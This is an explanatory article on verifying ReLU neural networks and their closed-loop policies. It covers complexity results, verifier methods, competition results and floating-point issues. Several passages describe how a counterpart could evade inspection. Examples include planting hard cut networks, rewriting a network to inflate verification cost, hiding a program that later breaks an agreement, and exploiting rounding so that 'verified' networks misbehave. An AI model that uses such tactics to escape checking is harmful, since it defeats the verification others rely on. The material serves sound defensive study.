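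Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2025), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, found a method of this kind for the related question of whether a single ReLU layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs. For a layer with d inputs, the method's running time grows as (d + 1)^d times a polynomial in the size of the layer. With five inputs, (d + 1)^d is 7,776, whereas 300^5 is about 2.4 trillion.

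In 2026, Froese and colleagues answered the open question of whether ordinary verification allows a similar shortcut. They proved that such a method would also give a shortcut for finding k mutual friends among n people, one that confines k to a separate factor, and most researchers believe that none exists. They also proved, assuming the conjecture about 3-SAT, that listing the pieces is close to the best possible method. OpenAI disproved that conjecture in October 2026, so a substantially faster method may exist. The first result needs only the assumption about groups of friends, which the disproof doesn't settle.

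Froese and colleagues show that checking a network with a single input is NP-hard if the network has enough layers, so limiting the number of inputs without also limiting the depth does not make exact checking tractable.

### What makes checking tractable

If a network has no ReLUs, every layer computes weighted sums plus constants, and so does the whole network. Bollig notes that checking it reduces to linear programming. But such a network can express very little. If it signs whenever a weighted sum of x1 and x2 stays below a limit, the offers it accepts fill one side of a straight line. It can't reproduce even the two-neuron counterpart, which signs exactly when the demands are within ten dollars of each other, because those offers form a strip with a border on both sides.

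Exact checking is also tractable if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Only ReLUs that are on for some inputs in the region and off for others count, so a large network may qualify too.

Another approach is to fix the number of inputs and choose an architecture whose pieces are easy to list. Ferlez and Shoukry give polynomial-time methods for two such architectures in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*. The first has a single hidden layer, where each neuron switches along a flat boundary set by its weights. The second is the two-level lattice, which computes a list of weighted sums, takes the smallest in each of several groups, and outputs the largest of those results. For example, |x1 − x2| has this form because it is the larger of x1 − x2 and x2 − x1. The lattice's boundaries are where two of the sums are equal. Both methods go through the regions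 between the boundaries and solve linear programs on each.

The time still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Converting an existing network to a lattice can also make it exponentially larger, because some deep networks contain exponentially many different linear pieces and a lattice must store each distinct weighted sum separately. The check is polynomial in the size of the lattice, but the lattice may be too large to write down.

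A network without negative weights is much easier to check because it is monotone, meaning that raising any input never lowers the output. Over a box of inputs, the output is largest when every input is at its upper limit and smallest when every input is at its lower limit. Two runs of the network therefore give the output's exact range, however many neurons or inputs there are. Such a network would suit a seller whose willingness to sign should never fall as the price rises. A term that should count against a deal can be entered with its sign reversed. But no such network can compute the gap between two demands, because the gap falls and then rises as one of them increases.

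### From NP-hard to hopeless

These theorems apply to methods that must work on every network. They don't give a minimum time for checking any particular network, or for checking networks of a given size, such as 300 neurons. The networks on which a verifier must be slow might not be the ones people build.

Even cut networks can be easy to check. If the graph's edges run only between two groups of vertices, the maximum cut contains every edge, and a simple coloring procedure finds it. If the graph can be drawn without crossing edges, a polynomial-time method finds the maximum cut. SAT solvers, which search for satisfying assignments to logical formulas, also often succeed on large practical problems.

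Soltanalian, who proved one of the hardness results, states that it doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify, or predict how long a verifier will take on them. Bournez and colleagues say that their worst-case analysis doesn't by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks. Answering these questions takes experiments, and the ACAS Xu results show that useful proofs are possible even though the general problem is NP-complete.

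The fact that most networks of that size are easy to check doesn't help the agent if the counterpart has a reason to avoid inspection, because the counterpart can choose the network. Suppose it secretly divides several hundred vertices into two groups, draws a graph with unusually many edges between them, and adds the corresponding cut network to its policy, which it sets to refuse a deal only when the cut is that large. The counterpart knows an input that triggers the refusal, but the agent has to find one or prove that none exists.

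NP-hardness alone doesn't guarantee that this trick will work. It implies that any given fast method fails on some graphs, but it doesn't give the counterpart a way to generate one, and a good solver may easily handle a graph with a planted cut. To be confident, the counterpart needs a way to generate problems that are hard on average, which cryptography tries to provide.

If the agent can't check a network, it can refuse to deal with it or ask the counterpart for a proof, which may be much easier to check than to find. Unless NP and coNP are equal, some true specifications have no short proof in any format, but many individual networks do have one. For example, a cut network might have 300 edges that form 100 triangles, with no edge in more than one triangle. Each triangle contributes at most 2 to the output for any input, so a list of the 100 triangles proves that the output never exceeds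 200. The agent can check the list in a fraction of a second, even if the triangles share vertices in a way that would have made them hard for it to find.

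## How verifiers prove a property, and how far they scale

Suppose a counterpart uses the triangle network to add up the gaps between three demands, each between 0 and 1, and walks away whenever the total reaches some limit k. The total never exceeds 2, so the counterpart accepts every offer if k is above 2. Proving this takes more work as k gets closer to 2. Interval arithmetic is enough for k = 7. For k = 4, the verifier has to approximate each neuron with a straight line, and for k = 3 it also has to split the problem into cases. At k = 2 the claim is false, because the demands 0, 1 and 0 make the counterpart walk away.

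### Bound propagation

Interval arithmetic, or interval bound propagation, works through the network one layer at a time. To get an upper bound on a weighted sum, it takes the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. For the triangle network, this gives the upper bound of 6.

Interval arithmetic takes little more time than running the network a few times, but it ignores that different neurons depend on the same inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, a and b, that range from −1 to 1. One layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next layer adds the results. The sum is 2a, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4, because it allows a + b and a − b to reach 2 at the same time.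 Such errors can multiply from layer to layer.

Linear relaxation avoids much of this error by expressing each bound in terms of the inputs. If a neuron's weighted sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output never rises above the straight line that joins the two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In the triangle network, the difference between two demands ranges from l = −1 to u = 1, so the line is (z + 1)/2. For one pair of demands, the lines of the two neurons add up to

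(x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1.

The demands cancel out, and the three pairs together give an upper bound of 3. This is above the true maximum of 2 because each line is too high in the middle. When all three demands are equal, every neuron outputs 0, but its line gives 1/2. For the two-neuron version with demands between 45 and 55, the same method gives an upper bound of 10, which is the true maximum, while interval arithmetic gives 20.

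In a deeper network, CROWN works backward from the output. It replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with a line, which leaves a weighted sum of the layer before, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. The signs of the weights then determine which corner of the input box gives the sum its highest value. A neuron that enters the sum with a negative weight needs a line below the ReLU instead of above it. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 works, and α-CROWN adjusts these slopes to get the best bound. Adjusting them wouldn't improve the upper bound for the triangle network, because every neuron there has a positive output weight.

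These methods are sound but incomplete. If the bound is good enough, the property holds. Otherwise, the result doesn't show whether a violation exists.

### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound makes the method complete. When the bound isn't good enough, the verifier picks a neuron that could be either on or off and computes a new bound for each case. For example, if it assumes that x1 is at least x2, the gap between them is exactly x1 − x2, so it doesn't need a line to bound the gap. The table shows this case.

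| Assumption | Expression for the upper bound | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| x1 ≥ x2 | (x1 − x2) + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| x1 ≥ x2 ≥ x3 | (x1 − x2) + (x2 − x3) + 1 | 2 |
| x1 ≥ x2 and x3 ≥ x2 | (x1 − x2) + (x3 − x2) + 1 | 3 |
| x1 ≥ x3 ≥ x2 | 2(x1 − x2) | 2 |
| x3 ≥ x1 ≥ x2 | 2(x3 − x2) | 2 |

The other half, where x2 is at least x1, mirrors this one. The search ends with six cases, one for each way to order three demands. In each case the total is twice the difference between the largest and smallest demand, so the total is at most 2. This proves that the counterpart accepts every offer if k = 3. The signs of three differences allow eight combinations, but two are contradictory (x1 > x2 > x3 > x1 and its reverse), and the search did not need to check them.

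A verifier can also split the inputs. If it cuts the range of each demand into thirds, it gets 27 small boxes, and interval arithmetic gives a bound of at most 2.67 in each, which also proves the case of k = 3. But n inputs produce 3^n boxes, which is 243 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu and too many to check for an image. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ones.

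Older methods solved a separate linear program for each case. The verifier α,β-CROWN instead builds each case's assumptions into the bound calculation, as extra numbers that it adjusts along with the slopes. The work is then mostly matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once.

Another option is to translate the problem for a general-purpose solver. In mixed-integer programming, some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a switch δ, which is either 0 or 1, and its output y must satisfy

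y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

These inequalities force y to equal z when δ is 1 and to equal 0 when δ is 0. The solver usually starts by allowing fractional values of δ. With l = −1 and u = 1, the last two inequalities become y ≤ δ and y ≤ z + 1 − δ, and adding them gives y ≤ (z + 1)/2, the same line as before. So the solver also starts with a bound of 3 and has to branch on the switches to improve it.

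SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure that checks arithmetic. Reluplex, the first verifier for ACAS Xu, was an SMT solver. NeuralSAT, a more recent verifier from George Mason University, also uses a technique from SAT solvers. When it finds that certain neurons can't all be on together, it records the combination and skips every later case that contains it.

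### The convex relaxation barrier

For the triangle network, a method that doesn't split and relaxes each neuron separately, using only the range of that neuron's weighted sum, can't get a bound below 3. The line joining the ReLU's values at −1 and 1 is already the lowest line above the ReLU on that range.

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed that most of the fast verifiers of the time share a limit of this kind. They described one framework that covers these methods and defined the best relaxation within it. They also proved that a popular alternative, solving a related "dual" problem, can't do better than this relaxation for ReLU and many other activation functions.

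They then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best relaxation for deep networks that recognize digits and small photographs. For each image, they compared the radius within which they could prove robustness with the radius at which an attack succeeded. The attack radius was consistently 1.5 to 5 times the proven radius, and the best relaxation gave only slightly larger proven radii than a method that needs far less computation. Computing the same relaxation faster therefore couldn't close the gap between the proven and attack radii.

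One way past the barrier is to bound a neuron's output using its individual inputs instead of only their weighted sum. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a fast method of this type that gives better bounds than the best relaxation in the older class. For ReLU(x1 − x2) with both demands between 0 and 1, the tightest upper bound of this type is the smaller of x1 and 1 − x2, while the old bound is their average. When both demands are 0, the new bound is 0, which is the correct output, while the old bound is 1/2. But when all the demands are 1/2, the new bound is still 1/2 for each of the six neurons, so the bound for the triangle network stays at 3.

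Multi-neuron methods look for inequalities that several neurons satisfy together. In the triangle network,

ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x3) + ReLU(x3 − x1) ≤ 1,

because the sum always equals the largest demand minus the smallest. The three separate lines only give 3/2. The other three neurons satisfy the same inequality in reverse order, so the total is at most 2, with no splitting at all.

An inequality like this is called a cutting plane. It holds for every real run of the network but excludes some combinations that the relaxation allowed. Useful ones are hard to find, since even 300 neurons form about 4.5 million groups of three. α,β-CROWN gets some of its cutting planes from its own search. When it rules out a violation with certain neuron states in one branch, it turns that result into an inequality that also improves the bounds in other branches.

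The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, suggest how much splitting and cutting planes contribute. It tries an attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and then gives up. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that it proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Part of this difference arises because some test sets deliberately exclude questions that basic bound propagation could answer. SuperSimple came much closer on counterexamples, finding 1,007 to α,β-CROWN's 1,182. But on one test set with planted counterexamples that standard attacks tend to miss, SuperSimple found none and α,β-CROWN found 45.

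### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organizers run all of them on rented machines of equal cost. Each question consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and the time limits in a test set normally total at most six hours. A verifier gains 10 points for a correct answer, gets 0 for no answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, so guessing raises its expected score only if the guess is right more than about 94% of the time. When two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample.

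Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN came first among seven verifiers in the main track of the 2025 competition. It settled 2,575 questions, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. In July 2026 it won again, among 13 verifiers, and settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%). The two years' results aren't directly comparable because the main track grew from 16 test sets to 24. Vibecheck came second in 2026, settling 3,108 questions. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

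The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN on seven of the 2026 test sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Settled | Of these, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 68 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 123 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 | 0 |
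| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 127 |
| Two-level lattices | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 20 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 |

The transformers use the same basic architecture as language models but are tiny, with two or three layers. Their designers also replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. But the designers had removed nearly every question with a counterexample, so this test set can't show whether a verifier claims to prove properties that are false. On other sets, the organizers counted ten of ACT's answers as wrong.

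### Why the number of parameters is a poor guide

The largest network in the table was easier for α,β-CROWN to verify than the transformers, which have about 1/2,000 as many parameters. Most of the competitors proved nothing about the smallest network, the 275-parameter drone network; only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck did. PyRAT, which answered every ACAS Xu question, settled 8 of the 80 questions about the drone network, none by proving a property.

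One reason is that a verifier only has to split neurons that are on for some inputs in the region and off for others. The VGG-16 questions range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. Changing one pixel affects only a small part of the early layers, which leaves fewer neurons to split. The drone questions instead cover a range of physical states, and the network combines the controller with a model of how the drone moves.

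A program called ReluSplitter illustrates the importance of undecided neurons by making a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z always lies between 1 and 3, so the neuron is always on. You can replace it with

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2,

which also equals z. But now there are two neurons, and both can switch. On a test set that includes networks altered in this general way, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 questions, while PyRAT settled 94. A counterpart that wants to make inspection more expensive can rewrite its network like this at no cost to its own performance.

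The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network was trained, and a larger box or a wider network doesn't always make it harder. The 2026 competition report describes six image classifiers, all trained for certification, that α,β-CROWN checked on 10,000 images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For one architecture and a radius of 2/255, the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the images, and widening the network raised this to 14.3%. At a radius of 8/255, where certified training restricts the network more severely, the figure was 1.3% for both widths.

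Memory still limits the size of network that can be checked. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs, or about a billion weights. The weights took up 4 gigabytes, and checking 2,048 input regions at once with CROWN took about 27 gigabytes. Dividing the calculation between two graphics processors halved the memory needed on each. In deeper networks, dividing it this way forced them to use interval arithmetic in some places, and in one network with six hidden layers the bounds changed by nearly 800. Dividing only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged but cut peak memory by less, between 34% and 39%. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights, so dividing the weights doesn't remove the memory limit.

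### Rounding

When the organizers of the 2025 competition replayed some counterexamples on different hardware, rounding differences made the same input violate the specification on one machine and satisfy it on another. They scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of 10^−6 for the violation. The table lists the verifiers whose number of wrong answers in the main track differed between the two scorings.

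| Verifier | Wrong answers, no tolerance | Wrong answers, tolerance of 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The more lenient rule produced more errors because the tolerance makes more counterexamples valid, and each of these can turn another verifier's claimed proof into a wrong answer. For instance, the triangle network's output never exceeds 2, but with a tolerance, an input that gives exactly 2 would count as a violation of that limit. SobolBox is a special case because it infers that a property holds from samples and searches, so its "proofs" aren't proofs even in exact arithmetic.

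The organizers changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample must now lie exactly within the input region, and a fixed reference program computes the output. If the output violates the specification only within a tolerance of 10^−4, the verifier that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organizers don't use the counterexample to mark another verifier's proof as wrong. They acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the details of the reference program.

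Borderline cases matter more when someone deliberately searches for them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard presented an efficient search for inputs that violate a property a complete verifier has supposedly proved. They warned that a verifier that ignores rounding offers no guarantee against an attacker who chooses the inputs or the weights.

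Szász and colleagues point out that this attack needs the verifier and the deployed network to use different numerical precision. Their own attack doesn't need this difference, and can instead exploit the order in which a machine adds numbers, which may change between runs on parallel hardware. They proved that the deployed network can differ arbitrarily from the exact one. Their attack needs no particular input because the machine triggers it.

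The rounding errors occur in the deployed network, so running the verifier in exact arithmetic doesn't help. Interval arithmetic that rounds outward at every step covers the deployed result if the verifier follows an order of additions that produces the most extreme value. But finding that order is a separate problem, and Szász and colleagues argue that soundness for deployed networks takes significantly more computation.

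A cautious agent can instead leave a margin for rounding. With ordinary rounding in double precision, the error in a sum of n numbers is at most about n × 2^−53 times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. For three amounts of up to 100 dollars, this bound is about 10^−13 dollars. For 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, the bound is about 6, more than the correct answer of 1. A verifier that adds such a margin at every layer could still prove properties of networks with moderate weights, unless the specification only barely holds. For a network built around enormous weights that cancel out, it would have to return "unknown", and the agent could refuse the deal.

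Some tools now take rounding into account. PyRAT's developers state that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses certificates based on a limit on how fast a network's output can change. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats the network as a C program, so that the proof covers the code that actually runs. It tests eight general software verifiers on 912 problems, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. Rounding errors are easier to bound in networks that use fixed-point numbers or integers. An agent could ask a counterpart to use such a network, or at least to commit to a particular machine, precision and order of operations.

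### Proofs that others can check

A verifier is a large program and can contain errors. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organizers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, one for α,β-CROWN, and none for PyRAT or Vibecheck. Even with the last three, a counterpart could deliberately choose a network that triggers an undiscovered bug.

The agent doesn't have to trust the verifier if it gets a proof that a much simpler program can check. For a claim that branch and bound has settled, the proof consists of the list of cases and a reason why each contains no violation. Take the claim that the triangle network's output never reaches 3, in the case x1 ≥ x2 ≥ x3. A violation would have to satisfy

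x1 ≤ 1, x3 ≥ 0 and 2x1 − 2x3 ≥ 3.

Doubling x1 ≤ 1 gives 2x1 ≤ 2, and doubling x3 ≥ 0 gives −2x3 ≤ 0. Adding these gives 2x1 − 2x3 ≤ 2, which contradicts the requirement of at least 3. The Farkas lemma guarantees that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, suitable multipliers produce a contradiction like this one. The solver has to find the multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply and add, which it can do with exact fractions, and confirm that the cases cover every possibility.

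The verifier Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, produces proofs of this kind. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built a checker for them inside a theorem prover, so the checker itself can be proved correct. The counterpart could then run any verifier on its own hardware, and the agent would need to check only the resulting proof.

A proof needs an entry for every case, so the proof from a search that went through millions of cases can be very long. The proof still describes the network in exact arithmetic, so the agent has to account for rounding separately. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require verifiers to supply proofs, though its organizers list this as a long-term goal.

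## Properties of a policy that acts over many steps

The ACAS Xu proofs cover one advisory at a time, but each advisory affects how the aircraft fly and therefore the network's next input. The same issue arises with a counterpart that bargains over several rounds, because its demand influences our reply, which influences its next demand.

Suppose that at the start of each round, the counterpart's network receives the gap g between the two demands. If the gap is at most 10 dollars, the counterpart signs. Otherwise, it moves its demand toward ours by ReLU(g − 10)/2 dollars. The table shows what happens when the gap starts at 30 dollars.

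| What we do each round | The gap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keep our demand the same | 30, 20, 15, 12.5, 11.25, ... | Approaches 10, but the counterpart never signs |
| Move our demand 1 dollar closer | 30, 19, 13.5, 10.75, 9.375 | The counterpart signs |
| Move our demand 6 dollars further away | 30, 26, 24, 23, 22.5, ... | Approaches 22, and the counterpart never signs |

The weights are the same in all three rows, so they can't settle by themselves whether the counterpart will sign. The checker also needs a model of the environment, which gives the next state for each current state and action. A policy and its environment together form a closed loop. If N is the network and P is the environment, the state after step k is

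x_k = P(x_(k−1), N(x_(k−1))).

The model of the environment doesn't have to be exact. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds a disturbance at every step that can take any value in a given set, and a proof must hold for all of those values. If the environment contains another agent, the checker must either have that agent's policy or account for every action that agent could take.

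### Questions with and without a time limit

Bounded reachability is the question of whether any allowed starting state leads the loop into a given set of states within T steps. If the set contains all the unsafe states, a "no" proves that the loop is safe for those T steps. The checker can unroll the loop by chaining T copies of the network and the environment. If the environment's rule is also piecewise linear, the unrolled loop amounts to a single pass through a deeper ReLU network.

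Unbounded safety means that the loop never reaches an unsafe state, however long it runs. Unrolling can't prove this, since it would take infinitely many copies. A proof can instead use an invariant, which is a set of states that the loop never leaves once it is inside.

In the third row of the table, each new gap is g/2 + 11. If g is between 12 and 30, the next gap is between 17 and 26, so the range from 12 to 30 is an invariant, and a gap that starts in it stays in it in every later round. The starting gap is 30, and the counterpart signs only when the gap is 10 or less, so it never signs.

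### How the number of steps affects the difficulty

In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues study ReLU networks of width 4 that receive their own output as their next input. They ask whether any starting point in a box leads to a given target region, and show how the difficulty of answering this depends on the time limit.

| Limit on the number of steps | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| T, written in unary | NP-complete |
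| T, written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

When the step limit is written in unary, with one mark per step, the question is at least as long as the run. A computer can then check a proposed violation by running the loop in time polynomial in the question's length. As with a single pass, a starting state that leads to a violation is a short proof that the property fails.

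When the number of steps is written in binary, 100 digits can express about 10^30 steps, so running the loop to check one proposed violation can take exponentially long compared with the length of the question. NEXP contains the yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time method, whereas the hardness of a single pass depends on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ.

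The proof turns the network into a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. One of the network's four numbers stores the tape to the left of the reading position, in the base-4 code with digits 1 and 3. Another stores the machine's internal state and the rest of the tape, and a third holds temporary values. The fourth is an error flag, which rises above zero when the machine reads an invalid digit and never returns to zero.

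A single fixed network of this kind can run any program on any input, because the program can be part of the starting number. Even estimating the lowest output to within any fixed error below 1/4 is undecidable if the number of steps has no limit.

### A policy that runs a counter program

Schilling and Zimmermann, in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, give a more elementary proof of undecidability. It uses two-counter machines, which are programs with numbered lines and two counters that hold whole numbers from zero up. Each line contains one of four instructions:

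- add 1 to a counter and go to the next line
- subtract 1 from a counter, unless it is already 0, and go to the next line
- jump to a given line if a counter is 0, and otherwise go to the next line
- stop

No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it will stop. The proof builds a network that carries out one instruction per pass.

Three numbers describe the machine at any moment: the current line p and the counters c0 and c1. These are the network's three inputs, and its three outputs are their values after the next instruction. For each line ℓ, a few neurons first check whether the machine is on that line:

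a = ReLU(ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) − 2·ReLU(p − ℓ)).

For whole numbers, a is 1 if p equals ℓ and 0 otherwise. A second group of neurons, the gadget for that line, then applies the instruction. For the first counter, the gadgets can take this form:

| Instruction on line ℓ | New c0 | New line |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to c0 | c0 + a | p + a |
| Subtract 1 from c0 | ReLU(c0 − a) | p + a |
| Jump to line m if c0 is 0 | c0 | p + a + (m − ℓ − 1)·ReLU(a − c0) |

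When a is 0, every gadget returns its inputs unchanged. When a is 1 and c0 is 0, the last gadget gives p + 1 + m − ℓ − 1, which equals m because p equals ℓ.

All the gadgets run in parallel. A program with k lines needs k − 1 of them, since "stop" needs none. At most one gadget changes the numbers on a given pass. The network adds up the gadgets' outputs and subtracts k − 2 copies of the inputs, which leaves only the updated numbers.

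The environment only feeds the outputs back as the next inputs. Starting from line 0 with both counters at 0, the loop reaches the "stop" line exactly when the program stops. A verifier that was correct for every closed loop could therefore determine, for any two-counter program, whether it stops, which is impossible.

This network has six hidden layers, whole-number weights, and a single starting state. Schilling and Zimmermann also describe a version with one hidden layer, though it needs more inputs. The check for the current line works because p is always a whole number. ReLU networks are continuous, so they can't jump from 0 to 1 between neighboring inputs. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, point out that an earlier undecidability proof for agents without memory wrongly relied on such a jump.

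A counter program can search the numbers one by one for a counterexample to a conjecture in number theory and stop if it finds one. If the counterpart runs this program and breaks its agreement when the program stops, proving that the counterpart will keep the agreement means proving the conjecture.

If the environment's update rule is piecewise linear, a checker can search for violations within one step, then two, and so on. It will eventually find a violation if one exists, but the search will never end if the policy is safe.

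### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result about stopping to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

To prove this, suppose a checker could decide the property, and assume that a program that never produces output lacks it (otherwise, the same argument applies to the opposite property). Let G be a program that has the property. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M, ignores the result, and then does whatever G does. If M stops, the new program computes the same thing as G and has the property. If M runs forever, the new program never produces output and lacks it. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, which is impossible, so no such checker exists.

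The same construction works for behavior, since a closed loop can run any program. A counterpart could run a program M in spare memory, accepting every fair offer until M stops and refusing them afterward. "Never refuses a fair offer" is then true exactly when M runs forever.

The theorem concerns what a program computes, so it doesn't cover facts about the weights themselves, such as how many are negative. It also doesn't cover what a policy does in its first thousand steps from a given start, because a checker can run those steps. And it only rules out a checker that is right about every program, so it is still possible to prove properties of many individual policies.

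### Policies with finite memory

These proofs require counters that can grow forever and a Turing machine tape stored with unlimited digits, but real computers have finite memory. Each move along the tape multiplies a stored number by 4, and Bournez and colleagues note that this also multiplies any error by 4. A rounding error of 2^−53, typical of double precision, would exceed 1 after 27 moves, while the stored numbers only range from 0 to 1. They also expect, but haven't proved, that the top two levels of difficulty disappear for networks that never increase the distance between two inputs.

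A policy with a fixed number of memory bits has finitely many states. If its environment also has finitely many states, and there are no random disturbances, the combined system must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same cycle forever. A checker can run the system from each starting state until this happens, so safety is decidable even over an unlimited number of steps.

Finite precision can also change the answer. In the bargaining example, if we keep our demand the same, the gap stays above 10 forever in exact arithmetic. But on a computer that stores the gap in double precision, the difference from 10 becomes too small to represent after 54 rounds, so the stored gap is exactly 10 and the counterpart signs.

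Running a policy on every possible memory state is feasible only when the memory is very small. Three 32-bit numbers can take about 8 × 10^28 combinations of values, which would take 2.5 trillion years to run at a billion states per second. A memory of a thousand 16-bit numbers has about 10^4816 states.

The checker needs little memory because it only has to store the current state and a count of the steps. This puts the problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

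Checking even a single pass is still hard when precision is limited. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) argues that checking networks with rounded numbers is PSPACE-hard, and thus harder than in exact arithmetic. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) attributes the added difficulty to the earlier paper's richer specification language, not to the rounding.

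The environment may still make the problem undecidable. Engineers usually describe positions and speeds with real numbers, and Schilling and Zimmermann note that reachability is undecidable in sufficiently complex environments even without a controller. If the policy has known, finite memory and the environment is finite, the obstacle is instead computing time. In both cases, the checker needs a method that avoids following every run.

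### Invariants and Lyapunov functions

To prove unbounded safety with an invariant, the checker must show that a set of states contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that one step from any state in the set stays in the set. The last condition concerns a single pass through the network combined with the environment's rule, so ordinary verifiers can check it.

Finding a suitable set is harder, and some safe policies have none that a verifier can use. If every safe two-counter network had an invariant made of finitely many flat-sided pieces, a computer could decide whether any such network is safe by alternating between running the loop to look for a violation and testing every possible invariant of this kind. One of the two searches would always succeed. But the question is undecidable, so some safe networks must have no such invariant. The counterpart can still choose a policy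 that has one and provide the invariant with the weights, so that the agent only has to check it.

A Lyapunov function proves that a loop settles at a particular state. It assigns each state a number V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. When we move our demand 6 dollars further away each round, V(g) = |g − 22| works for gaps g from 12 to 30, because the gap's distance from 22 halves each round. Two ReLU neurons can compute this function.

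Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show how to check such a function with α,β-CROWN. They join the policy, the environment and V into one calculation and ask whether

V(next state) − V(current state) < 0

for every state in a box. All three parts can be neural networks. The loop must also stay inside the box, which follows if it starts in a region where V is below some level and that whole region fits in the box. V only goes down, so the region is an invariant.

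V can't decrease any further at the target, and close to it the decrease becomes too small to distinguish from rounding error. Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance there. *Hyperlyve* instead excludes from its check a box that extends 10^−6 from the target in each direction.

Engineers can find V by training a network on sample states, using a verifier to find counterexamples, and retraining with those included. *Hyperlyve* uses a ReLU network for V and checks each of its flat pieces separately. The lowest value of V on a piece is at a corner, so evaluating the corners shows whether V is positive. In one example with two state variables, an early candidate with eight neurons had 16 pieces and failed on ten of them. *Hyperlyve* also proves that checking whether V is positive is coNP-complete, as is checking whether it decreases.

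Another method does most of the reasoning about the environment separately from the network check. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes VerSAILLE, which starts with a proof that a system stays safe forever if every action obeys a certain rule. An ordinary verifier then checks that the network always obeys the rule, so the safety proof applies to any network that passes. Its developers demonstrated this on airborne collision avoidance. An agent could use the same safety proof for many counterparts and check only the rule for each new network.

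### What closed-loop tools can prove

Many closed-loop tools only work up to a time limit. They calculate a set that contains every state the loop could be in after one step, then use that set to calculate the next one. *Vancomycert* explains that errors in these sets compound, so the tools can't provide guarantees without a time limit.

This can happen quickly with interval arithmetic. Suppose the gap g starts between 12 and 30 and we move our demand 6 dollars further away each round. The new gap is g − ReLU(g − 10)/2 + 6, but interval arithmetic treats the two terms that contain g as unrelated.

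| Round | True range of the gap | Range from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 to 26 | 8 to 35 |
| 2 | 19.5 to 24 | 1.5 to 41 |
| 3 | 20.75 to 23 | −8 to 47 |

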